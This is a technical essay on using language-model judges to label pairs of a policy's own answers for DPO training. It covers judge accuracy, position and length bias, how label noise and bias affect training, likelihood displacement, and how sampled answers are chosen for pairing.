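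However, these figures measure agreement with one annotator, who may also have been guessing. Meta found that people also agreed with one another less when the answers were similar. If the annotators had chosen at random in the last row, even a perfect judge would have scored 50%. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the decline comes from the judge's errors.

Answers can also be similar in wording but not in quality. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested judges on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The best judge, which combined several language models, matched 68.6% of the votes overall and 68.2% in a subset of similar responses. With the same instructions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored less than half a percentage point lower on that subset than overall.

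This result is encouraging but doesn't directly apply to self-generated pairs. The answers came from 20 different models, and the accuracy figures exclude tie votes, which removes many of the pairs where people couldn't pick the better answer.

Some of the 68.6% agreement may also come from the judge and the voters both preferring longer answers. A rule that always picked the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes. In a subset where the shorter answer had won, GPT-4o matched only 52.7%. Judge accuracy still matters in practice. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with human votes was the best predictor of how much people liked the models trained with it.

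### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Researchers can separate the judge's mistakes from the annotators' by using questions with known answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built a test of this kind:

1. Take difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, each with a program that can check the answer.
2. Sample several responses to each question from GPT-4o.
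3. Keep only the questions to which GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect responses.
4. Have a second model check the grading, and drop responses that the program rejected only because of their format.
5. Pair one correct response with one incorrect response to the same question.

This produced 350 pairs. Both responses in a pair come from the same model and are similar in style, so a judge can't rely on the incorrect one looking worse. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to recognise its own correct answer.

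Most of the judges below are language models that received the same detailed instructions, which include writing their own answer before comparing the two responses. The exceptions are GPT-4o with a plain prompt and the reward model.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model | 64.3% |
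| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, highest reasoning setting | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's performance as only slightly better than random guessing, because they take 50% as the baseline. Each prompted judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself or calls a tie both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would pick the correct response twice on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. If GPT-4o gave consistent verdicts on 70% of pairs, a score of 50.9% would mean that about 73% of those verdicts were correct.

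The scoring also complicates the comparison with reward models. The order of the two responses doesn't affect a reward model's scores, so random guessing would give it 50%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same developer scored 62.3%, while the language model it was built from scored 40.9% as a prompted judge. Some of that difference probably comes from the penalty for inconsistency.

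Models that reason at length before answering scored highest. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, judged all of the programming pairs correctly and 90% of the reasoning pairs, but only 68% of the knowledge pairs. Long reasoning can expose a faulty step, but it helps less when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

A model's skill as a judge closely followed its skill at answering the same questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 64.6% of them correctly and scored 64.3% as a judge. For GPT-4o, the figures were 54.6% and 56.6%. These results qualify Guo and colleagues' point that choosing between answers is easier than writing one. The point held for mathematics, where GPT-4o answered 59% of the questions correctly and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. In programming, GPT-4o did better at answering (74%) than at judging (60%).

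Models have become much better at such questions since early 2025, so a current model would probably judge these 350 pairs more accurately. But in self-rewarding, the model judges pairs built from its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs seem to have been harder in general. Still, Claude was more accurate than GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs but less accurate than GPT-4o on Claude's.

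Frick and colleagues ran a similar test with responses from more models and an easier scoring rule. They sampled 32 responses to each question from one of four models, paired correct responses with incorrect ones, and asked judges for a single verdict on each pair, with the order randomised, so random guessing gives 50%. The judges' average accuracy over five subjects ranged from 56% to 69%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 68% when instructed to write its own answer first and 59% with a plainer prompt. With the better prompt, it got 86% on mathematics but only 54% on programming. Picking the longer response was correct 46% of the time, so a preference for length doesn't help here, although it matches human votes on Chatbot Arena more often than not.

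In these tests, one response is right and the other is wrong, but judges miss this large difference because both responses look equally convincing. Both tests also leave out questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the results apply to questions it gets right only some of the time. A training loop that uses everyday requests will contain fewer hidden errors of this kind, but more pairs with no clear winner.

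### Swapping the order and asking again

Most prompts have no answer key, but inconsistent verdicts can still reveal mistakes. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which one is better, so a judge that picks a different answer after a swap must have been wrong at least once, unless the answers are equally good.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used this to test four language models as judges of news summaries. Four systems, possibly including some of the judges, summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian*.

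One of them, GPT-OSS-120b, also served as a judge. The longer of two original summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The researchers then had every summary rewritten to about a tenth of its article's length, which reduced the longer summary's win rate to 57%.

When the summaries were nearly equal in length, their order became important. If the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Random picks would change on half of the pairs, but would favour both positions equally. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on only 1%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the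 summary next to the article.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a clear difference in quality. Their evidence is mixed. The flipped pairs were barely more alike than the stable ones, averaging 0.876 against 0.868 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning that has a maximum of 1. The summaries in each pair also came from different models, and nobody collected human verdicts on them. The experiment shows that judges can be very inconsistent on similar texts, but it doesn't measure how often they would flip on two samples from one policy.

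Position bias does less lasting harm in self-generated pairs than length bias. Two samples from one policy arrive in random order, so the better answer is in the position the judge favours about half the time. The resulting errors behave like label noise and don't push the policy towards any particular kind of answer. Length is a property of the answer itself, so a policy can learn to exploit a judge's preference for longer answers.

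Judging in both orders makes it possible to estimate position bias and remove it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe a judge's choice using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of picking answer A divided by the probability of picking B. If $\theta$ is the strength of the preference for A and $\beta$ is the bias towards the first position, then

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta,$$

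where $\ell_{AB}$ is the log-odds when A comes first and $\ell_{BA}$ when B does. Adding the two equations removes the bias, and subtracting them removes the preference. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The formula implies that an unbiased version of the judge would pick A 62% of the time, and that this judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 71% of the time. With only one order, there would be no way to separate the preference from the bias. The method assumes that a judge's bias is the same on every pair. It also needs many pairs when the judge returns only verdicts and no probabilities.

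A judge can also change its verdict when asked again about the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, with the order of the answers randomised. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common one, but the rate varied widely between questions. The typical question had only 4% to 6% of such verdicts, while 28% of questions had more than 20%. Because the order varied, these figures reflect position bias as well as chance. The two answers also came from different models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, not one.

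Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately out of 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, while repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If those errors are roughly normal and the true gap is 0.36 points, a judge that scores each answer once would give the better answer the higher score only about two times in three.

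Asking the judge repeatedly helps if its errors are independent. In the simple model at the start of this section, averaging 16 scores per answer would cut the judge's error to a quarter. A judge that labelled 58% of pairs correctly would then reach 75%. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. But on the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%.

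But a majority vote only recovers the verdict a judge gives most often, which may be wrong. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions. Zarei and colleagues also found instability that repeating the same question would mostly have missed. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts when they repeated identical requests, but 24% when they changed the prompt to allow ties and kept the layout the same, even counting only pairs where it picked a winner both times.

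### Letting the judge call a tie

A forced choice makes the judge pick a winner in every pair, even when there is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't be used to work out how often a pair is truly tied. Suppose 60% of verdicts favour answer A. There may be no ties, with 60% of judgements truly favouring A. Or half of the judgements may be ties, with 30% truly favouring A and 20% favouring B, and the ties splitting in the same 3:2 ratio when the judge has to choose. Both possibilities produce the same data, so collecting more doesn't help.

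Adding a tie option didn't work well by itself. When Zarei and colleagues allowed the answer "Equal" in a comparison, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. With GPT-5-mini and the article first, it rose from 27% to 39%. Outright reversals became less common, but on 26% of pairs the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet offering it raised that judge's disagreement from 53% to 70% in the same layout.

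The Equal option, which lets judges declare a tie, worked better when the judges also had to reflect. They first wrote an analysis of each summary's factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, then compared the summaries on each criterion separately. Combining reflection with the Equal option cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with using the criteria alone. But using the criteria alone was often worse than an ordinary forced choice, so the improvement over ordinary judging is less certain. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was 28% with an ordinary forced choice, 74% with the criteria alone, and 36% with the criteria, reflection and the Equal option.

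Much of the new consistency came from ties. With both changes, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. A training loop that kept only consistent winners would discard most of its comparisons. This may still be worthwhile, since a policy can always generate more answers.

A verdict of "Equal" doesn't prove that two answers are equally good. Pairs that received it in both orders were somewhat more alike (average similarity 0.893) than pairs with a winner (0.865). But among judges looking at the same pairs, the share of "Equal" verdicts ranged from 0% to 26%. In a small test with GPT-OSS-120b, the share fell from 12.7% at the lowest reasoning setting to 2.3% at the highest. More reasoning may have helped the judge find real differences, or made it more likely to report differences that didn't exist.

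### When people disagree

Verdicts can split evenly for three reasons. The two answers may be equally good, in which case neither label is wrong. One may be better in a way that the judge can't detect, as with the right and wrong answers from GPT-4o. Or people may see the difference clearly and disagree about which answer they prefer.

The two answers about basil could belong to this last group. A beginner might consistently prefer the advice to remove the flowers, while someone who tends to overwater might consistently prefer the exact instruction about the soil. Giving the pair a single label would treat one reader's preference as everyone's.

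Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single forced choice. An answer key or an expert can identify a difference that the judge missed. For matters of taste, researchers need several people to judge the same pair, with ties allowed, and ideally to judge it again later. If each person sticks to their choice but the choices differ between people, their tastes differ. If people often change their minds or call a tie, the difference is probably too small to matter to them.

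People often disagree about which answer is better, even when the answers come from different models. Yagubyan cites human agreement rates of 81% for MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and 66% for Chatbot Arena. Meta found that agreement falls as answers become more similar, so people would probably agree less often on two samples from one model.

Disagreement between people limits how accurate any judge can appear. If two people choosing between the same two answers agree 66% of the time, a judge that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen person on at most 78% of pairs. It would match only 66% if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best judge that Frick and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes scored 68.6%, so it could already be close to the limit. This comparison is rough, because ties may be counted differently in the 66%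 and 68.6% figures.

Raters can also disagree in a consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues studied a public dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same summaries. They used the other raters' verdicts to predict whether each person would prefer one summary or call a tie. Their predictions were correct for 69% of the crowdworkers' verdicts but only 44% of the experts'. When they added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose to 65% for the experts and fell to 42% for the crowdworkers. GPT-4o-mini's preferences were evidently closer to the experts'. A policy trained on its labels would tend to learn what the experts liked, even where most of the raters preferred the other summary.

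## What does a model learn from pairs that barely differ?

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, as with the advice about basil, the label is nearly random. A model can still learn from many such labels if the judge is right slightly more often than wrong and its mistakes don't all favor the same kind of answer. How much the model learns also depends on what else differs between the answers.

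### How random errors cancel out

At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight of 0.5, whatever its label. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the direction of a pair's update but leaves its size unchanged. If correct labels would produce an average update $g$, and random errors flip a fraction $e$ of the labels, the expected update is

$$(1-e)\,g + e\,(-g) = (1-2e)\,g.$$

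The update still points in the right direction, but it is shorter. It is half its full length when the labels are 75% accurate, a fifth when they are 60% accurate, and zero when they are 50% accurate.

The random variation between pairs doesn't shrink in the same way. Over $n$ pairs, the useful part of the update grows in proportion to $(1-2e)\,n$ and the random part in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so their ratio is proportional to $(1-2e)\sqrt{n}$. Matching the ratio that perfect labels would give therefore takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, which is four times as many at 75% label accuracy, 25 times at 60% and 100 times at 55%.

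Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved an error bound with the same dependence on the flip rate. The bound applies to a simplified policy and a modified DPO loss that corrects for a known flip rate. Ordinary DPO gives correct and flipped labels equal weight only at the start of training. Once the policy's log-ratios imply a 90% chance that the better answer wins, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 and a flipped one 0.9.

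This imbalance makes the policy less confident, but it doesn't reverse its ranking as long as the error rate $e$ is below one half. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *ROPO* that if an answer's true win probability is $P$, a policy trained with ordinary DPO will in theory imply a probability of $P + (1-2P)\,e$. With a 25% error rate, 90% becomes 70%.

Real training runs have a limited number of pairs, so flipped labels do make the trained model worse. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a public dataset, and the win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B against an older OpenAI model fell from 90.6% to 82.7%. On Reddit summaries, the win rate of Llama-2-7B against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from 56.8% to 35.2%. Extra passes over the same noisy pairs generally made the results worse. Label errors cancel only across different pairs, so a policy that can keep generating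 new pairs has an advantage.

Reward models also degrade gradually as their training labels get noisier. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on a standard benchmark when its training labels had no added noise. The score fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels made random, 75.7% with half, and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when every label was random.

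### Why real mistakes cost less than random flips

Real judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a mistake matters less, while random flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse both kinds of error. In their second model, the chance of a correct label follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a parameter for the judge's uncertainty, so errors become rarer as the gap between the true scores grows.

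The bell-curve model of judge accuracy makes it possible to estimate the saving. If a policy's answers vary in quality with standard deviation $s$ and the judge's errors have standard deviation $t$, the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

times what a perfect judge would achieve on the same samples. Suppose also that a pair's useful push is proportional to its quality gap. The cost of mistakes is then much lower than for random flips at the same accuracy:

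| Label accuracy | Useful signal left, random flips | Useful signal left, errors mostly on close pairs | Pairs needed, random flips | Pairs needed, errors mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 95% | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 75% | 50% | 71% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 60% | 20% | 31% | 25 times | about 10 times |

An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used errors of this kind. Drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry formula changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still followed the same trend as with perfect labels, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

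These estimates compare a flawed judge with a perfect one on the same pairs. Close pairs are still less useful than clear ones, because the policy learns little from a close pair even when the label is correct. When $s$ is much smaller than $t$, halving $s$ roughly halves both the size of the gaps and the judge's ability to detect them, so the average gap between chosen and rejected answers falls to about a quarter. If the irrelevant differences between answers stay as large as before, the policy needs about 16 times as many pairs to learn the same thing equally reliably.

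### Why bias doesn't average out

Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In 100 pairs, longer answers will win about 20 more times than they lose, give or take 10. In 10,000 pairs, they will win about 2,000 more times than they lose, give or take 100. More pairs therefore make the bias towards length more certain. The bias influences close pairs most, because there is little difference in quality to outweigh it.

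Training can also turn a slight bias into a strong one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines biases that human raters share because of their circumstances, gives the example of a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this adds only about 0.12 to the difference between two scores. The policy that DPO aims for multiplies the probability of an answer with score $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that difference would multiply the favoured answer's probability relative to the other's by about 3.3, if training reached that policy.

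Direct comparisons of noise and bias give mixed results. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a system to predict human ratings from several judges' scores, after corrupting some of the ratings. The system still explained over half of the variation in ratings when 30% of the ratings had random noise, but less than 40% of the variation when half of the ratings were systematically distorted. This comparison is rough because the amounts of corruption differed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, reward models performed almost as well when the researchers shifted the labels systematically. A shift that affects all ratings alike may be harmless because, unlike a preference for length, it doesn't favour any particular kind of answer.

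### Learning from the difference alone

A model can learn from a consistent difference between two answers even when both answers are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on answers with different numbers of bold section headings.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
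|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with three sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections against three | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model towards three sections, fewer than it already wrote. DPO instead pushed the model in the direction of the difference, towards more sections, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal section counts left the model's own count almost unchanged. The unequal pairs differed by only one heading, but the label always favoured the response with more. This is encouraging for self-generated pairs, which may also differ only slightly. It is also a warning, because a judge that consistently prefers headings could produce the same result by accident.

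A second experiment tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model each answered 50,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. No judge compared the answers, so some labels were wrong. The larger model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and training it only to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the drop after reversing the labels suggests that it came from the difference in quality between the two models' answers.

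To measure how much the size of the gap matters, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, which gave an average quality gap for each dataset. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, on each dataset. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off.

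The labels didn't have to be precise. For the best small-model combination, which paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, GPT-4o agreed with the rule "the larger model wins" on 80.5% of pairs. Training with that rule raised the policy's average from 57.2 to 63.4, and training on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o raised it to 62.9.

However, all 21 datasets pair answers from two different models, so one side is better on average even before judging. Two random samples from one policy have no average gap until a judge chooses between them. Under the bell-curve model, a judge with 75% accuracy would create an average gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. For that gap to reach 0.55 points on the five-point scale, the quality of a policy's answers to the same prompt would need a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Many everyday prompts probably don't produce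 that much variation, although picking extremes from a larger set of samples widens the gap.

Geng and colleagues also proved, for a simple classifier, that learning from a noisy difference can work. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the alignment of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher with the truth, where 1 is perfect. The useful signal is

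$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,(1-\alpha_0^2).$$

What the student learns depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. The teachers' errors add a misleading signal, but in a model with many parameters they rarely align with the student's own errors, so most pairs of teachers help if training stops in time. A strong student learns less from the same gap because the second factor shrinks as the student improves, from 0.75 at an alignment of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9.

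### The case for close pairs

A wide gap in quality often comes with other differences, such as in tone or layout, and a policy can learn those too. *DCRM* proposes a score for pairs that counts the difference in quality as a share of the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance (the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other), and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if its reward margin is large and its answers are otherwise alike.

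The researchers trained small models on 60,000 prompts with pairs from several sources. For single-model pairs, they sampled five answers and paired the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. For two-model pairs, they took one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Source of the pairs | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
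|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.57% | 14.15% |
| The policy's own samples | 22.36% | 22.80% |
| Gemma only | 15.89% | 24.57% |
| Mistral only | 15.49% | 19.43% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model picks the winner | 14.13% | 20.01% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always wins | 13.26% | 10.31% |

LLaMA-2 learned far more from pairs of its own samples than from any others. Their average DCRM was four times that of the mixed pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single-source pairs were the extremes of five samples. But the Gemma-only and Mistral-only pairs had the same advantage and beat the mixed pairs by less than two points. Most of LLaMA-2's improvement therefore seems to come from training on its own writing, not just from using a single source. LLaMA-3.2, however, did best on Gemma's answers.

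The last row contrasts with delta learning, because always preferring answers from Gemma, the stronger model, left LLaMA-3.2 worse than before training. The researchers found consistent differences in style between the two sources, such as more emojis in Gemma's answers, and the trained models learned these differences. In a self-generated pair, either answer is equally likely to contain the emojis. Unless the judge likes or dislikes emojis, their effect should average out along with the label noise.

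Across many training runs, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. The reward margin alone correlated at 0.43, while edit distance and the difference in log-probability correlated at −0.51 and −0.55. The benefit levelled off at high values of DCRM.

The researchers then used the score to select pairs. Their "best-of-$N^2$" method keeps the pair with the highest DCRM among all possible pairings of the $N$ answers, instead of pairing the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. For pairs of the policy's own samples, this raised the win rate of LLaMA-3.2 from 22.80% to 24.77%, but that of LLaMA-2 only from 22.36% to 22.41%. The researchers suspect that LLaMA-2's answers were already so alike that there was little left to gain. Similarity helps only if a meaningful difference remains. When they ignored the reward margin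 and picked the most similar answers, LLaMA-2's win rate was only 14.81%.

The training pairs themselves give weaker support for the theory. GPT-4o-mini listed the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs per source. In pairs of LLaMA-2's own samples, 41.8% of the differences were relevant to quality and favoured the chosen answer, compared with 39.9% in mixed pairs. With 600 differences per source, that gap could easily be due to chance.

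### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

Another risk of very similar pairs is that the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so other answers become more probable. This does no harm if those answers are as good as the chosen one, but they can mean the opposite.

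Razin and colleagues trained models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of that probability moved to "Yes".

The cause is how a model computes its logits. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and compares it with a similar list for each token. DPO moves the hidden state towards the chosen token's list and away from the rejected token's, so whatever the two lists have in common cancels out. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so what remains may have little to do with disagreement, and the update may also move the hidden state towards the list for an unrelated or opposite word.

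Suppose "No", "Yes" and "Never" start with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%. If an update leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, raises that of "Yes" by 3 and lowers that of "Never" by 3, the new probabilities are about 30%, 70% and 0.1%. "No" is now about 340 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen even though the model now usually says "Yes".

Longer answers can have the same problem. To detect it, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over all the tokens of the chosen answer, giving a total $a$, and do the same for the rejected answer, giving $b$. Their similarity score, called CHES, is

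$$\text{CHES} = \langle a, b\rangle - \lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where the first term measures how far the two totals point the same way and the second is the squared length of $a$. They divided a public dataset into groups by this score and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers' probabilities fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Edit distance didn't predict the effect. This helps reconcile the danger of similar pairs with the results in *DCRM*: answers can share much of their wording and still differ in ways that matter to the model, or use different words for what the model represents as nearly the same answer.

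In the most worrying test, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often by training them on pairs of their own answers. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model. If a judge found that only one was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new requests fell by similar amounts.

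Judging the close pairs more accurately wouldn't have prevented the fall in refusal rates, because breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Refusal rates rose when the researchers removed similar pairs, keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

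Displacement isn't always so damaging. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to acceptable answers. If the policy became less likely to write either basil answer, it would probably write similar advice instead. Unlike training on a single large batch, online training may also catch some problems, since bad answers that become more probable will turn up in later samples, where the judge can reject them.

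Similar answers may also interfere with each other across pairs. Kim and colleagues found that training on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability, but training on the whole dataset made many chosen answers less probable. They attribute the drop partly to answers in different pairs having similar meanings. Changing the loss can help. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to control the chosen answer's probability. But according to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026), many losses based on the margin between two answers still make both less probable.

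Displacement may also explain an exception in the delta learning experiments. Training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion one made the policy worse, and the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect this drop was harmful because both answers were much better than the policy's own, so training made good behaviour less likely.

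### Does the gap matter, or the quality of the chosen answer?

Pairs with a wide quality gap often have a better chosen answer too, so it is hard to tell whether the gap or the chosen answer's quality helps. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests the two factors separately, using the same starting policy as Geng and colleagues. The researchers scored several answers to each prompt with a reward model, then built datasets that varied one factor while keeping the other constant or nearly constant.

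When the gap between chosen and rejected answers was similar, improving the chosen answers raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen answers were identical, widening the gap raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. In one of these comparisons, the average reward margin more than tripled, from 1.34 to 4.51, but the win rate rose only from 28.4% to 29.2%. The researchers conclude that a wide gap helps mainly because the chosen answers tend to be better when the gap is wide.

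Geng and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Once chosen answers were about as good as the policy's own, improving them further added little, and the gap was the main predictor of success. Different benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, many of them tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the other study's gain of 7.1 to 8.7 points was on a conversation benchmark. In the same comparisons, better chosen answers raised scores on school mathematics by only 0.7 to 2.8 points. The narrow gaps may also have been wide enough that widening them further would not help. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 1.34 means the chosen answer would win 79% of the time. Neither study tests many pairs as close as the two basil answers.

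A formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows why some gap is essential. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, and the two answers in a pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If the judge chooses at random between two samples from the same policy, winners and losers have the same distribution, so the ratio between them is 1 and the best policy is the starting policy. If the judge is right slightly more often than wrong, good answers are slightly more common among winners than losers, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the difference. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is 10% more common among winners than losers becomes about 2.6 times as probable, before normalization.

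When both samples come from one policy, the quality gap between them and the quality of the chosen answer also can't vary separately. Under the bell-curve model, the answer a perfect judge chooses is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the policy's mean quality, and the rejected answer is the same amount below it. With a less accurate judge, both figures shrink equally.

A policy has much less to learn from imitating its own answers than from imitating outside answers, which can be better than what it usually writes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested pairs with high-quality outside answers as the chosen ones and the policy's own answers as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs reached a win rate of 37.6%, and simply imitating the chosen answers reached 35.8%. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse when it imitated its own answers. Most of what a policy learns from its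 own samples therefore has to come from the contrast between them.

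## Which samples should be paired?

Sampling more than two answers per prompt from the policy can increase the contrast between the two that are paired. Most of the training loops described earlier sample between 4 and 16 answers and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one, a rule known as best-versus-worst selection.

### What extra samples buy

If the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the scores of two random answers are on average 1.13 standard deviations apart. The highest and lowest of five scores are on average 2.33 apart, and this gap grows slowly with more answers, to 3.53 with 16 and 5.49 with 200.

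However, an extreme score is partly luck. The answer with the highest score is probably good, but the judge has probably overrated it too. Suppose again that true quality varies with standard deviation $s$ and the judge's errors vary with standard deviation $t$. If two answers have a reward margin of $m$, the average quality gap between them is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\,m.$$

On average, half of the margin reflects a real difference in quality when $s$ and $t$ are equal, and a fifth does when the judge's errors vary twice as much as quality does. The table shows what best-versus-worst selection would achieve if $s$ and $t$ were equal.

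| Answers per prompt | Average reward margin, in standard deviations of the scores | Average quality gap, in standard deviations of true quality | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.64 | 92% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 2.50 | 99% |
| 200 | 5.49 | 3.88 | nearly 100% |

Luck alone is therefore no reason to stop at two answers. In every row, half of the margin comes from luck, but the real half grows as more answers are sampled, and the labels become more accurate.

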